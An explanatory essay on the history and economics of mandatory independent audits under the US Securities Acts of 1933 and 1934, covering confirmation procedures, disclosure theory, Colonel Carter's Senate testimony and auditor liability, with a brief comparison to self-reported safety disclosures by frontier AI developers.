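# Why US securities law came to require independent audits, and whether frontier AI disclosure will follow

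## What does an independent audit add to a company's own report?

In an independent audit, an accountant with no stake in a company examines its accounts and signs an opinion on them for the people who rely on them. In the United States, companies that sell shares or bonds to the public must publish financial statements and have an independent accountant audit them. The requirement goes back to the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. People who write rules for AI have recently looked to the audit requirement as a possible model, because much of what the public knows about the safety of AI systems comes from the companies that build them.

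An audit involves three parties. The company makes a claim, such as that it holds $40 million in cash, and the auditor tests it. The reader, who may be a shareholder, lender or potential investor, acts on the claim. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a professional body, says in *The five elements* that there must be at least one intended reader other than the company. ICAEW explains in *Three party relationship* that the auditor need not know the readers by name but must be able to picture a typical one, since otherwise it is hard to judge which standard suits the claim.

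Disclosure is the information a company publishes or files about itself because a law, a listing rule or its own promise requires it. Disclosure that no independent party has checked is self-reporting. In an attestation, an independent party reports whether the company's claim meets stated criteria. An audit is an attestation for which that party gathers and tests evidence, including bank records and contracts that the public never sees.

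The company condenses a mass of data into a readable statement, and the auditor investigates whether the data support it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, separates these jobs in its *AT Section 101*, which bars whoever attests to a claim from also taking responsibility for it. The criteria for evaluating the claim must be unbiased, measurable, complete and relevant. If they are so vague that competent people would come up with quite different measurements, the accountant should turn the work down. Competent people would measure a company's cash in much the same way, but they could disagree about whether a factory is "well run" until someone defined the term.

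### A cash balance, checked with the bank

Suppose the $40 million sits in thirty bank accounts. The auditor asks the bank for the balances directly rather than relying on statements from the finance director, because anyone prepared to invent a balance can also forge a statement. Accountants call this step confirmation, and PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets out how it works for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation* (2023), the duty to confirm cash was new, although most auditors already did so.

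The auditor, not the company, chooses which accounts to confirm, sends the request directly to the bank and receives the reply directly from it. The request may leave the balance blank for the bank to fill in. A blank request gives better evidence than one that asks the bank to agree to a printed figure, but it takes more effort to answer and may bring fewer replies. When a reply arrives, the auditor checks for signs of tampering, such as an unfamiliar return address or a missing signature. If the bank sends its answer to the company by mistake, the auditor asks for it again. If the bank doesn't answer, the auditor follows up and then looks for other evidence, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website.

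If the bank reports $25 million where the company reported $40 million, the auditor has to work out whether the accounts are misstated, the company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing and catching errors) have failed, or both. The auditor should also consider asking the bank about loans and guarantees, because the cash a company holds may be borrowed.

A company's cash sits in a few dozen places, but its sales may come from thousands of customers, and no auditor writes to all of them. The auditor tests a sample and draws an inference about the rest. If 50 of 1,000 invoices are fictitious, a random sample of 60 will include at least one fake about 96% of the time. If only five are fictitious, the chance falls to about 27%. Auditors therefore also use what they know of the business. When they choose which bank accounts to check, the PCAOB expects them to consider how the company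 manages its cash and what arrangements it has with outsiders.

Some discrepancies are not material. A gap of $3,000 in our company's cash would change nobody's mind about the shares, while a gap of $15 million probably would. Under the US Supreme Court's test, which PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the total mix of information.

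Once the auditor has done enough of this for cash, sales, debts and the other accounts, they sign an opinion. In a clean (or "unqualified") opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position. If the auditor finds a material error and the company will not correct it, they give a qualified or adverse opinion instead.

A clean audit opinion gives reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty, that a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Obtaining that assurance is the auditor's first objective under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*. The standards generally describe the risk as "low" or "acceptable" without setting a number, though *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) gives 5% as a common rule of thumb.

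Limited assurance takes less testing than reasonable assurance and ends in a weaker conclusion. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers claims other than past accounts, an accountant giving limited assurance reports only whether anything they noticed suggests a material misstatement. To check the $40 million, that accountant might question the treasurer and compare the balance with last year's, while an auditor giving reasonable assurance would write to the bank. "I noticed nothing wrong" and "the figure is fair" can sound much alike to a reader, but the second conclusion takes much more work to support.

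### Why readers discount an unchecked statement

Without an auditor, the company would still publish its $40 million, but a company with only $5 million could publish the same figure just as easily. A reader who cannot tell the two companies apart has to price them the same.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, treat the reader's problem as one of expected value. Say that a share is worth $100 if the accounts are right and $60 if they hide a material misstatement, and that 10% of companies misstate. A buyer who cares only about the average outcome will pay

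0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 dollars

for either share. The sound company loses $4 a share through no fault of its own, and the unsound one gains $36. Lenders protect themselves in the same way, by charging more interest or by refusing to lend. The discount can also feed on itself. If half the sound companies decline to sell at $96, unsound companies make up 18% of those that remain, and the price drops to about $93.

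In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that a seller that may stay silent but cannot get away with a lie will reveal everything, even if no law requires it.

Suppose four companies hold $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million. If none discloses its balance, readers will guess that each holds the average, $25 million. The two richest companies therefore gain by disclosing. Readers then know that each silent company holds $10 million or $20 million and guess $15 million, so the company with $20 million discloses too. The poorest company still has nothing to gain by disclosing, but readers can infer from its silence that it holds $10 million.

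The argument works only if several conditions hold at once. Readers must be able to verify what a company reveals, or a penalty must make lying pointless. Revealing must cost nothing. Readers must know that the company has the information, since otherwise its silence may only mean ignorance, and they must notice the silence and infer that the information is unfavorable. They must also know which way the company would like to mislead them. If any of these conditions fails, some companies stay silent. For example, if proof costs $6 million, the company with $20 million will say nothing, because it would net $14 million by disclosing, while readers assume it has $15 million if it stays silent.

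The two results are compatible because Grossman and Milgrom's applies to claims that readers can verify. Companies volunteer those claims, and readers discount the others. Outside shareholders cannot look into a company's bank account, so they can verify the balance only if someone with access, such as an auditor, checks it for them. If anything, Grossman and Milgrom's result is an argument against *compelling* audits, not against auditing itself, since sound companies should buy an audit voluntarily where it is cheap and readers are alert.

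Some companies buy audits voluntarily. Simunic and Stein cite a 1985 study by O'Keefe and Barefield of 881 small, closely held US companies, of which 132 (15%) had done so. Among those buyers, 57% said their most important reason was credibility with outsiders. Closely held companies have few outsiders to convince, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of what large public companies would do if the law didn't require audits.

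### Finding a misstatement and reporting it

An audit removes the discount only so far as the auditor is any good, and an auditor can fail by missing a misstatement or by finding one and keeping quiet. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, built both failures into a definition that Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count among the two most cited in the field. Audit quality, on this definition, is the joint probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and also report it:

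chance of catching a misstatement = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found

Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies misstate their accounts. Auditors find 80% of the misstatements and raise no false alarms, so every sound company gets a clean opinion. The table compares an auditor who reports half of the misstatements he finds with one who reports 80% of them. It uses the share prices from the earlier example.

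| | No audit | Reports 50% of findings | Reports 80% of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatements caught, out of 100 | 0 | 40 | 64 |
| Misstatements that slip through | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| Clean opinions | none | 960 | 936 |
| Share of clean opinions that are wrong | – | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| What a buyer pays for a share | $96.00 | $97.50 (with a clean opinion) | $98.46 (with a clean opinion) |

The two auditors are equally skilled, and the whole improvement from 40% to 64% comes from greater willingness to report. Skill alone would do less here. An auditor who found every misstatement but reported only half would catch 50%. (In practice a company often corrects its accounts once the auditor objects, and then gets its clean opinion after all. Counted that way, the shares of wrong opinions are 6.0% and 3.6%.)

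In the example, an auditor who did no work and signed everything would still be right about 900 of the 1,000 companies. Doxey and colleagues argue that audit quality should mean accuracy, measured by how often audited accounts turn out to contain material misstatements, and they consider a case of this kind as an objection. They answer that the worry about the idle auditor is a worry about future inaccuracy, which would show up across many audits. That seems right for the market as a whole, although the measure counts only errors that somebody later discovers. Their answer is less helpful to someone reading a single audit opinion. Audit regulators instead check whether the auditor did the work that would have exposed a misstatement if there had been one.

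### Why an auditor would report bad news

The chance that an auditor will report a misstatement it has found depends on its independence, meaning freedom from financial, employment or other ties to the company that could bias its judgement. Younkins (1983), in *A History of Auditors' Independence in the U.S.*, recounts an analysis by Sharaf and Mautz, who concluded that an auditor must be free to choose the tests, examine any part of the business, and state the results without interference. The first two freedoms make the auditor more likely to find a misstatement, and the third makes it more likely that the misstatement is disclosed.

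An auditor's independence is strained from the start because the company being audited normally hires and pays the auditor. Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future profit to an audit firm and will leave if the firm reports a misstatement. If the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its silence will be exposed, staying silent is profitable on average unless exposure would cost it more than $20 million. That cost would come mainly from a damaged reputation and legal liability.

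Readers rely on an auditor's reputation because they cannot watch the audit. In an example from Simunic and Stein, readers put the chance of a material error at 50% before the audit and trust the auditor's name to mean tests that catch 99% of errors. After a clean opinion, they put the remaining risk at 1%. If the auditor has cut corners and the tests catch only 90% of errors, the true risk is 9%, but readers cannot tell the difference from the opinion. Publishing the details of the tests would not solve this, because readers would have no reason to believe that the auditor had carried them out.

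DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms have more reason to be honest. A firm caught shielding one client could lose many others, so their business acts as a kind of bond for its good behaviour. Simunic and Stein doubt part of the reasoning because it assumes that an auditor's costs on a client fall with experience, which nobody had then demonstrated.

Legal liability lets investors sue an auditor to recover their losses, a right that the 1933 Act wrote into federal law. An auditor can defend himself by showing that he did the work with due care, so the threat of a suit affects how he conducts the audit as well as what he reports. In 1942 the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which administers the securities laws, considered agreements in which a client promised to cover its auditor's liability for negligence. In an opinion that Younkins quotes, he held that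 such a promise removes or greatly weakens "one of the major stimuli to objective and unbiased consideration" of the problems in an audit.

It is harder to say how strong the threat of official action is in practice. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresentation, or 17%, the SEC charged the auditor who had signed off on the accounts. As they point out, auditors are unlikely to have been complicit in every case, so the figure alone cannot show whether enforcement was too weak.

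Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now publish frameworks describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, along with reports on the models they release. Much of this information is self-reported, so readers are rather like investors with unaudited accounts. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called the assurance system for financial accounting "an obvious referent for AI assurance" in *Financial Assurance* (2024).

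## Why did Congress require independent audits in 1933?

President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for a law on the sale of securities at the end of March 1933, and he signed the Securities Act on May 27. The act required companies offering shares or bonds to the public to file financial statements certified by an independent accountant. Colonel Arthur Carter, an accountant, had asked for this requirement when he testified to the Senate, and he is usually credited with persuading it to drop a plan for government auditors. But the bill he was discussing probably never provided for routine government audits, and Congress enacted a different bill, whose drafters were working from British law.

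### Checks on companies before 1933

In 1911 Kansas passed an influential law regulating the sale of shares and bonds, and by 1933 nearly every state had such a law. Under these "blue sky" laws, a state official could often forbid a sale he thought unfair to buyers, however much the company had disclosed. The Department of Commerce, in *A Study of the Economic and Legal Aspects* (1933), an appendix to the Senate hearings, credited the state laws with suppressing many frauds but complained that they differed so much that a swindler could carry on in another state. Large companies were a further problem because even a trained accountant could not value a business spread over many states and countries without a detailed investigation.

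By 1933, Britain had required company audits, on and off, for almost ninety years. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 made companies appoint auditors to report to the shareholders on the balance sheet. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856 and left audits to model rules that a company could adopt or strike out. After the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, Parliament made audits compulsory for newly registered limited-liability banks, and in 1900 it restored the requirement for all registered companies. The auditor could not be a director or officer of the company, but did not yet have to be a professional accountant. Under the Companies Act of 1929, a prospectus also had to include the auditors' report on three years of profits. Audits had therefore been compulsory in Britain for a generation when Americans turned to British law in 1933.

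Before 1933, an audit in the United States was mostly a private arrangement between a company and an accountant. British chartered accountants had brought the practice over in the 1880s, and by 1933 there were about 15,000 state-licensed certified public accountants (CPAs). They had some written guidance, including Robert Montgomery's textbook, in print since 1912, and Federal Reserve Board bulletins from 1917 and 1929 on how to check a company's accounts, but it is unclear how closely they followed it. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978), a study of what Congress expected of auditors, found no evidence that firms other than Montgomery's own applied his book, and the accounting historians Wiesen consulted thought that practice varied a good deal from firm to firm.

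Auditors were also in a weak position with their clients. George O. May, the senior partner of Price, Waterhouse & Co. and the best-known accountant in the country, warned in 1926 that auditors usually held office "at the pleasure of the officers of the company". The next year William Ripley, a Harvard economist, made much the same complaint to a wider public in his book *Main Street and Wall Street*. In *I Ask the Profession to Stand Still*, a history of the American accounting profession, Doron (2011) credits Ripley with spurring May to press for reform while the profession's other leaders held back.

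May worked with the New York Stock Exchange. In the 1920s J. M. B. Hoxsey, an official of the Exchange's listing committee, began urging companies to improve their accounts. From April 1932 the Exchange asked every company applying to list securities to promise that an independent accountant would audit its future annual statements. The accountant's certificate had to describe the scope of the audit and any reservations. The Exchange's president announced the policy on January 6, 1933, and said that the only exceptions so far had been for certain railroads. The audit had to be at least as extensive as the one described in the Federal Reserve's 1929 bulletin.

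As Wiesen reports it, the announcement concerned companies that applied for a listing, although Doron describes the rule as covering all listed companies. A company already on the Exchange would apparently have had to comply only when it applied to list new securities. The rule also did not protect buyers of securities that traded elsewhere, which were the ones that most worried supporters of a federal law.

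### The crash and Ivar Kreuger

The Dow Jones index of industrial shares fell by almost 90% between September 1929 and July 1932. Garland Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which first administered the Securities Act, gave a radio talk about the Act in September 1933. Ferguson (1933) said in *New U.S. Securities Law* that the collapses of the depression had made people aware of the need for such a law, but that the need was much older.

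President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for a federal securities law in August 1919, when swindlers were persuading holders of war bonds to swap them for worthless shares. Representative Edward Taylor of Colorado introduced a bill that year modeled on the British Companies Act. Another bill, from Representative Edward Denison of Illinois, later passed the House but not the Senate. Congress therefore had most of the idea for the 1933 law ten years before the crash, but only after the crash were there enough votes to pass it.

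It is less clear that the crash gave Congress a reason to require *audits*. The Department of Commerce estimated that $50 billion of stocks and bonds were issued from 1919 to 1931, and thought that a considerable part of the money had gone into securities with little or no value. Time's *National Affairs* column reported that a Commerce expert had shocked the House hearings by calling half of the total undesirable or worthless. Some buyers of these securities would have stayed away if they had seen honest accounts. But a company with poor prospects, such as a mining company with no ore, can still publish accurate accounts, and speculators who expect to sell within a week may not read them.

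The collapse of Ivar Kreuger's companies looks like a much better argument for requiring audits. Kreuger was a Swedish financier who lent money to governments in return for monopolies on the sale of matches, and he raised much of the money from American investors. He shot himself in Paris in March 1932. Investigators then found that many of the assets in his companies' books did not exist and that he had forged a large quantity of Italian government bonds. Auditors confirm assets with third parties to catch this kind of fraud.

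The Exchange began asking for audits the month after Kreuger died. The scandal may well have sped up the Exchange's decision, but Hoxsey and May had been working toward the policy for years. The Senate committee that considered the securities bill had taken testimony on Kreuger in January 1933, but none of the testimony on auditing that Wiesen quotes from the hearings a few months later mentions him.

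One exchange suggests that the witnesses were not thinking about the Kreuger case. Huston Thompson, one of the drafters of the original bill, told the Senate committee that if he were a director of a large corporation he would hire the best accountants he could find, and gave "Ernst & Ernst, or somebody like them" as an example. Ernst & Ernst had audited International Match, Kreuger's American company. If the senators had been drawing on the Kreuger case, they would presumably have asked how a company with a reputable auditor could collapse as it did, and what an auditor should do about assets held overseas. They would also have had to consider that compulsory audits might not have stopped Kreuger.

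### Did the first bill provide for government auditors?

Congress could have accepted a company's sworn figures, sent government auditors to check them, or required the company to hire a private auditor. Historians disagree about what the original bill required. Wiesen writes that the Senate committee changed the bill from requiring government audits to requiring private ones. The SEC Historical Society writes in *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* that the drafts called for audits only where a company's statements seemed to be in doubt.

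The Senate hearings on the bill, S. 875, fit the Historical Society's version better. Time reported that the bill required companies to file their facts with the FTC under oath, and its article mentioned a registration fee but no auditors. Carter objected that the FTC could not do its duty "by merely accepting a statement" that no independent accountant had examined. He would have had no reason to make this objection if the bill already had government accountants audit companies. Senator Robert Reynolds of North Carolina described a government audit as a suggestion from his colleague Alben Barkley, and he later asked Carter to suppose that the committee decided to hire several hundred auditors "in the final passage" of the bill.

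The bill did give the FTC power to investigate a company's affairs. Carter and Ferdinand Pecora, the committee's lawyer, discussed how thoroughly the FTC should re-examine a filing before cancelling a registration. Section 8(e) of the final Act kept a power of this kind. When deciding whether to stop an offering, the FTC could inspect the company's books and demand a balance sheet certified by an accountant it approved.

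On this evidence, the original bill relied on sworn statements, with officials examining suspicious cases. Wiesen is right that the FTC would have done any checking, and he may have had those examinations in mind when he wrote of federal audits. He concedes that the idea of federal auditors was "never advanced beyond a preliminary consideration". The senators dropped an option that a few of them had raised at the hearing, rather than rejecting a plan.

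### Colonel Carter's testimony

Carter was the managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants. The SEC Historical Society believes he was the only representative of the organized accounting profession to appear before the Senate committee. He asked it to require an independent audit of every company that registered securities.

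Carter began by saying that 85% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. Senator Thomas Gore of Oklahoma concluded that requiring audits would add no expense. "Not to them," Carter replied. The chairman pointed out that the bill also covered unlisted companies, and Carter said that those were the ones that ought to have audits.

Barkley wondered why a company's controller, its chief accounting officer, could not do the audit. An association of controllers had sent a witness the day before, and Barkley thought a controller must know something about auditing. Carter agreed, but said a controller was still an employee who took orders from his superiors. "We audit the controllers," Carter said. When Barkley asked, "Who audits you?", Carter answered, "Our conscience."

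Carter's answer has become famous, partly because the SEC and later the PCAOB were given the job of overseeing auditors. In 1933 it was close to the truth. State licensing varied widely in quality, and most CPAs belonged to neither of the two rival national associations, the American Institute of Accountants and the American Society of Certified Public Accountants. Newspapers soon stopped mentioning Carter's testimony, and Doron suspects that his imperious tone was one reason it made so little impression at the time.

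The senators pressed Carter hardest on cost. He said accountants charged about $25 a day on average, with juniors at $15 or $20 and partners at $100. He thought an average company paid $500 to $700 a year for its audit. A small car dealer might need two and a half days, which would come to $250 even at a partner's rate. Senator Hamilton Kean of New Jersey objected that the well-known firms charged more than $25, and Carter repeated that he was giving an average.

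Carter's estimates were much lower than May's. When May testified on the 1934 bill, he said that a yearly audit of Standard Oil of New Jersey, with its several hundred companies, would probably cost at least $250,000. The two men were describing very different businesses. Wiesen also thinks that Carter stressed how cheap private audits were to prevent federal ones, and that May stressed how expensive they were because he did not want Congress to require them every year. Kean asked both men about cost but never asked why their answers were so far apart.

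Carter argued that government auditors would take longer, because a firm that had audited a company for twenty years already knew its business and the weak spots in its accounts, while a government employee would start from nothing. This was a fair point about large companies, especially as the final Act allowed only twenty days between filing and sale, but it did not apply to a new company that had never had an auditor. Carter also did not mention that the firm might have a financial interest in keeping a client of twenty years. Wiesen notes that the committee gave little attention to independence, although government auditors would have had the obvious advantage of not being paid directly by the company.

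Carter also warned that investors were "too prone to regard balance sheets and income accounts as positive and indisputable statements", when such figures depended on somebody's judgement of what assets were worth. He therefore objected to a clause that made a company officer swear that the statements were correct. He thought an officer could honestly swear only to the best of his knowledge and belief. He said the public would trust the accounts even more if the government examined them.

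The argument had some merit, and the drafters shared the concern. Time reported that the bill made it a crime to suggest that registration meant federal approval. But the argument also applies to private auditors. If Congress requires every company to obtain an accountant's certificate, investors may mistake the certificate for a guarantee. Carter wanted the law to require an opinion while reminding everyone that it was only an opinion, and the senators did not ask him how an ordinary investor would tell an opinion from a guarantee.

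### Could the government have done the work?

Reynolds asked Carter what would be wrong with hiring five or six hundred auditors from the profession. Carter doubted that auditors would leave private practice for government jobs unless the government made it worth their while. Reynolds said the registration fees would pay for it. Carter replied that Washington would need more buildings to house them. Reynolds said that in that case they had better not pass the bill, though Wiesen could not tell whether he was joking.

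Nobody seems to have compared the fee with the cost of an audit. The fee was one hundredth of 1% of the value of an issue, so a company selling $1 million of bonds would have paid $100, enough for four days of an accountant's time at Carter's average rate. A company would have had to issue $6 million of securities for its fee to cover a $600 audit, the middle of Carter's range.

The total would not have gone far either. If companies had gone on issuing securities at the pace of 1919 to 1931, about $3.8 billion a year, the fees would have brought in

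$3.8 billion × 0.0001 = $380,000 a year

or roughly $630 for each of six hundred auditors. Carter's rates were what firms charged their clients, and a government accountant on a salary would have cost less. Even so, $630 would not have paid a junior for a year, and the same fees had to cover the rest of the FTC's work under the Act. The estimate is also generous, because few companies were issuing securities in 1933.

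Congress could have raised the fee to pay for federal auditors. A fee of a tenth of 1% would have brought in $3.8 million, and companies would not have had to pay for a private audit at the time of an offering. But nobody proposed a way to fund federal auditors, so the shortage of money remained a reason to drop them.

The government already had experience with this sort of work. Federal examiners inspected national banks, and railroads had to file uniform reports. According to Wiesen, neither system had been very effective, and the senators do not seem to have considered either one in the hearings. If they had, they would have had some evidence on whether public employees could audit a large industrial company, and could have tested Carter's low opinion of those employees against it.

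Congress also considered a compromise in which private accountants would do the audits under a federal license. The idea went back to at least 1899. Senator James Couzens of Michigan thought it feasible because the tax authorities already approved the people who represented taxpayers before them. In Britain, the accountants' own institutes admitted and disciplined their members, but Ollie Butler, a Commerce Department lawyer who had helped to draft the bill, wrongly believed that the British government had absolute control over auditors.

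Robert Healy, the FTC's chief counsel, raised licensing again in 1934. He said he would be pleased to see accountants hold a "dignified position of responsibility under Federal laws" and report to the shareholders instead of the directors. The committee's chairman thought it already had enough to deal with. So accountants remained private and state-licensed, and companies kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

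### Four explanations for the choice

The desire to stop fraud explains the securities law much better than it explains the audit requirement. A committee trying to prevent false balance sheets would have wanted to know what auditors checked, what they missed and how often they gave way to their clients. In the testimony that Wiesen quotes, the senators hardly touched on these questions and were far more interested in how to make directors answer for what they signed. The Senate committee warned in its report that investors would be no better off than before if a director could escape blame by pointing to an accountant's statement. The committee evidently did not see the accountant as its main protection against dishonest companies.

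The habits of large companies are a better explanation. If Carter's figure was even roughly right, Congress was extending to all companies that sold securities to the public something that most of the big ones already bought. That would explain why there was so little argument about it. It also fits how the final text was written. In early April, James Landis, a Harvard law professor, went to Washington, where he, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran wrote a replacement for the original House bill. Landis later recalled that they had started from the British Companies Act. The House passed a bill that grew out of their draft, and negotiators from the two chambers used the House version as the basis for a common text. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Securities act of 1933* (1933), the law that Congress enacted was H.R. 5480, not the Senate bill on which Carter had testified.

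Carter may not deserve the credit for the audit requirement. Landis wrote in 1959 that May had been "strangely opposed to our proposed requirements for independent accountants", and "our" suggests that the House drafters regarded the requirement as their own. They might still have taken it from Carter. Landis remembered leaving for Washington on a Thursday in early April, which can hardly have been before April 6. The House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee's *Federal securities act* (1933) hearings had ended on April 5, and newspapers had already covered the Senate session at which Carter spoke. These dates are consistent with Carter having persuaded the drafters, but also with his having merely told the senators about an idea that Landis and Cohen would have found in the British Act anyway. Doron regards Carter's effect as unclear, and calls the story a myth in the title of his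 paper, *The Colonel Carter myth and the Securities Act* (2015).

Existing practice only partly explains the requirement, because the law applied well beyond it. Small companies raising money for the first time were unlikely to have had an auditor, so the requirement was a real change for them. Carter had said openly that these were the companies that needed it.

The lack of staff and money explains why government auditors were never a serious alternative to independent ones. Carter doubted that the government could recruit enough auditors, and the proposed fee would have raised far too little to pay for them. But the shortage does not explain why Congress required independent audits instead of stopping at sworn statements, which would have cost the government even less.

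The profession also stood to gain, since Carter was asking Congress to make thousands of companies buy what he and his colleagues sold. A PCAOB board member said in a later speech, *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, that Congress had accepted "the profession's proposal". The historian Robert Chatov went further, arguing that accountants had encouraged Congress to confuse accounting principles, which govern how a company presents its figures, with auditing standards, which govern how an auditor checks them, so that the profession could keep control of both. John Carey, who ran the American Institute for many years, conceded that accountants may have taken advantage of some such confusion.

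The profession did not act like a successful lobby, which weakens this explanation. Its two national associations were feuding. Carey himself wrote that the Institute had made no effective preparation for the legislation, although the demand for reform had been building for years. Carter seems to have gone to the hearings on his own initiative, and Doron repeats a report that he did so partly to show that American accountants were independent of the Institute and its British-born leaders. May, the most authoritative spokesman for the large firms, opposed the requirement. Those firms already had the big companies as clients, so they had less to gain from compulsory audits. The Act also exposed them to lawsuits from investors, a liability May called "unduly drastic".

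Self-interest did shape the arguments Congress heard. Carter praised private auditors whenever he criticized government ones, and no witness defended the government auditors. Senators who knew little about the subject heard the comparison only from him. Still, the profession's influence is clearer in what Congress left alone, such as licensing and a company's right to choose its auditor, than in the audit requirement itself. British law and the Exchange's rule would have led Congress toward private audits even if Carter had not testified.

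### How much thought did Congress give to auditors?

Wiesen concluded that Congress debated the securities laws fairly thoroughly but took little interest in what auditors would do. Much of his evidence is in the transcript. Carter's testimony had filled less than eight pages, and he was still explaining what an independent audit was for, when the chairman said he "would like to get through with this". After one more page on financial statements, Carter moved on to salesmen's commissions. Senators asked him the same questions more than once about British law and what an auditor's opinion meant.

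The officials who would have to administer the law were not much better informed. The chairman asked Healy whether an auditor would look behind a company's books and consider whether its assets were worth the values shown there. Healy said he found it hard to answer "because I do not know what they do". Landis, who became an FTC commissioner after the Act passed, spoke to Carter's society in New York that October. In that speech, *The Securities Act of 1933*, Landis (1933) told the accountants that their field was still "much of a heathenish mystery" to him.

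In a later release on auditor independence, the SEC (1958) wrote that the Senate committee had considered "at some length" whether the benefits of an independent audit justified the expense. Wiesen treats claims of this kind as a misreading of the hearings, but the SEC has a point about the expense. Gore, Reynolds, Kean and Alva Adams of Colorado all questioned Carter about what companies would have to pay, and one of them took him through the daily rates. They did not ask what a company would get for its $600, and the committee did not discuss what work an auditor should do.

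By the time Wiesen wrote, some people at the SEC had been arguing that Congress gave up federal auditors in return for a promise from the profession. They said private auditors therefore owed the public what government auditors would have owed it, including reports to the authorities when a client broke the law. If there was never a serious plan for federal auditors, there was not much of a bargain. That conclusion suited the accountants, and the American Institute's successor published Wiesen's study, which was research for the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities. The transcript still supports the conclusion, and according to the study's foreword, both sides had made too much of the decision.

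Landis, Cohen and Corcoran drafted the Act in private, so the hearings show only part of the thinking behind it. The thin testimony therefore does not show that Congress was careless about the audit requirement. Congress also made accountants liable to investors for mistakes in the statements they certified, which went further than British law did at the time. Legislators who cannot say exactly what auditors should check can still make them liable for checking badly and leave them to work out the details. Wiesen thinks this may be why Congress showed so little interest in auditing the following year.

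Some of the vagueness was deliberate. When Senator Frederick Steiwer of Oregon noticed that the Exchange demanded more information from companies than the bill did, Thompson explained that the drafters were trying to keep it short. The bill ran to about 30 pages, against more than 300 for the British Act, and the FTC would fill in the details through rules with the force of law. Cohen later told Chatov that the main idea had been to give the agency power. Leaving the details to the agency made sense while auditing practice was changing quickly. In 1933 the Institute and the Exchange were still working out a standard form of audit report, and a detailed list of auditing procedures in the statute might have been out of date within a year or two.

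This approach made the job harder for the officials who had to write the rules. Healy became one of the first commissioners of the SEC, which took over the Act from the FTC in 1934. In 1937 he recalled weeks of argument over what to ask of companies and "the difficulty even of finding a definition for the word 'audit'".

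## What did the 1933 and 1934 Acts require?

The Securities Act of 1933 required an independent accountant to certify a company's financial statements whenever it offered new securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the SEC require certified statements every year from companies listed on a stock exchange. Neither Act explained how to conduct an audit. If investors sued an accountant for certifying false statements, a court would decide whether the audit had been adequate.

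### What a company had to file

A company that wanted to sell shares or bonds to the public first had to file a registration statement with the FTC or, from 1934, with the SEC. Schedule A of the 1933 Act lists the required contents. Item 25 calls for a balance sheet no more than 90 days old, showing the company's assets and what they cost, its debts, and its surplus (roughly what remains after subtracting the debts and the shareholders' stated capital). Item 26 calls for a profit and loss statement for the latest year and the two before it. An independent accountant had to certify these statements, although a company could file its newest balance sheet uncertified if it added a certified one less than a year old.

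Barr (1957) recounts in *Some Challenges in Financial Reporting for Regulatory Agencies* that the House committee wanted figures that would give "an intelligent idea" of a company's position and earnings. Congress let the FTC decide their form and amount of detail, and gave it the power to prescribe accounting methods.

The first large companies to register produced much less readable documents. *Practice Under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act* (Starkey and Henderson, 1934), a pair of talks by an accountant and a lawyer, describes the filing of American Water Works and Electric. The auditor's certificate alone was 1,350 words long, and the full filing was about 1,800 pages. A copy of it all would have cost an investor $360. Starkey, the accountant, said his firm needed at least twice as long for a registration as for an ordinary annual audit of the same client. He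 blamed both the FTC's demands for historical detail and the fear of leaving something out.

Under section 7 of the Act, the company also had to file the accountant's written consent to being named. Investors could sue an accountant only if he had consented, and only over the part he had certified. In *Accountants and the Securities Act*, an address to the American Institute of Accountants, Gordon (1933) described the responsibilities an accountant took on by signing.

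Under the Act, a registration statement had to be true on the date it took effect, normally twenty days after filing. If an accountant signed a correct balance sheet on March 1 and the company's main warehouse burned down on March 15, the balance sheet could be misleading by the time anyone bought the shares. Gordon remarked that only a prophet could accurately state the facts twenty days ahead. The FTC's rules therefore let the accountant state what he believed on the date of his certificate, if he reported anything he learned before the effective date. He could also escape liability by writing to the FTC and the company to withdraw before that date.

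### Who could sue the accountant

Before 1933, investors who lost money on badly audited accounts could seldom recover it from the auditor. The leading case was Ultramares v. Touche, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a balance sheet that showed a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., to be worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. The accountants had supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders, and a finance company called Ultramares relied on one when it lent Stern money.

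Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for mere negligence. If they were, he wrote, a thoughtless slip might expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A client could sue its auditor for carelessness because the two had a contract, but an outsider had to prove fraud. Gordon noted that a court could treat sufficiently gross negligence as evidence of fraud.

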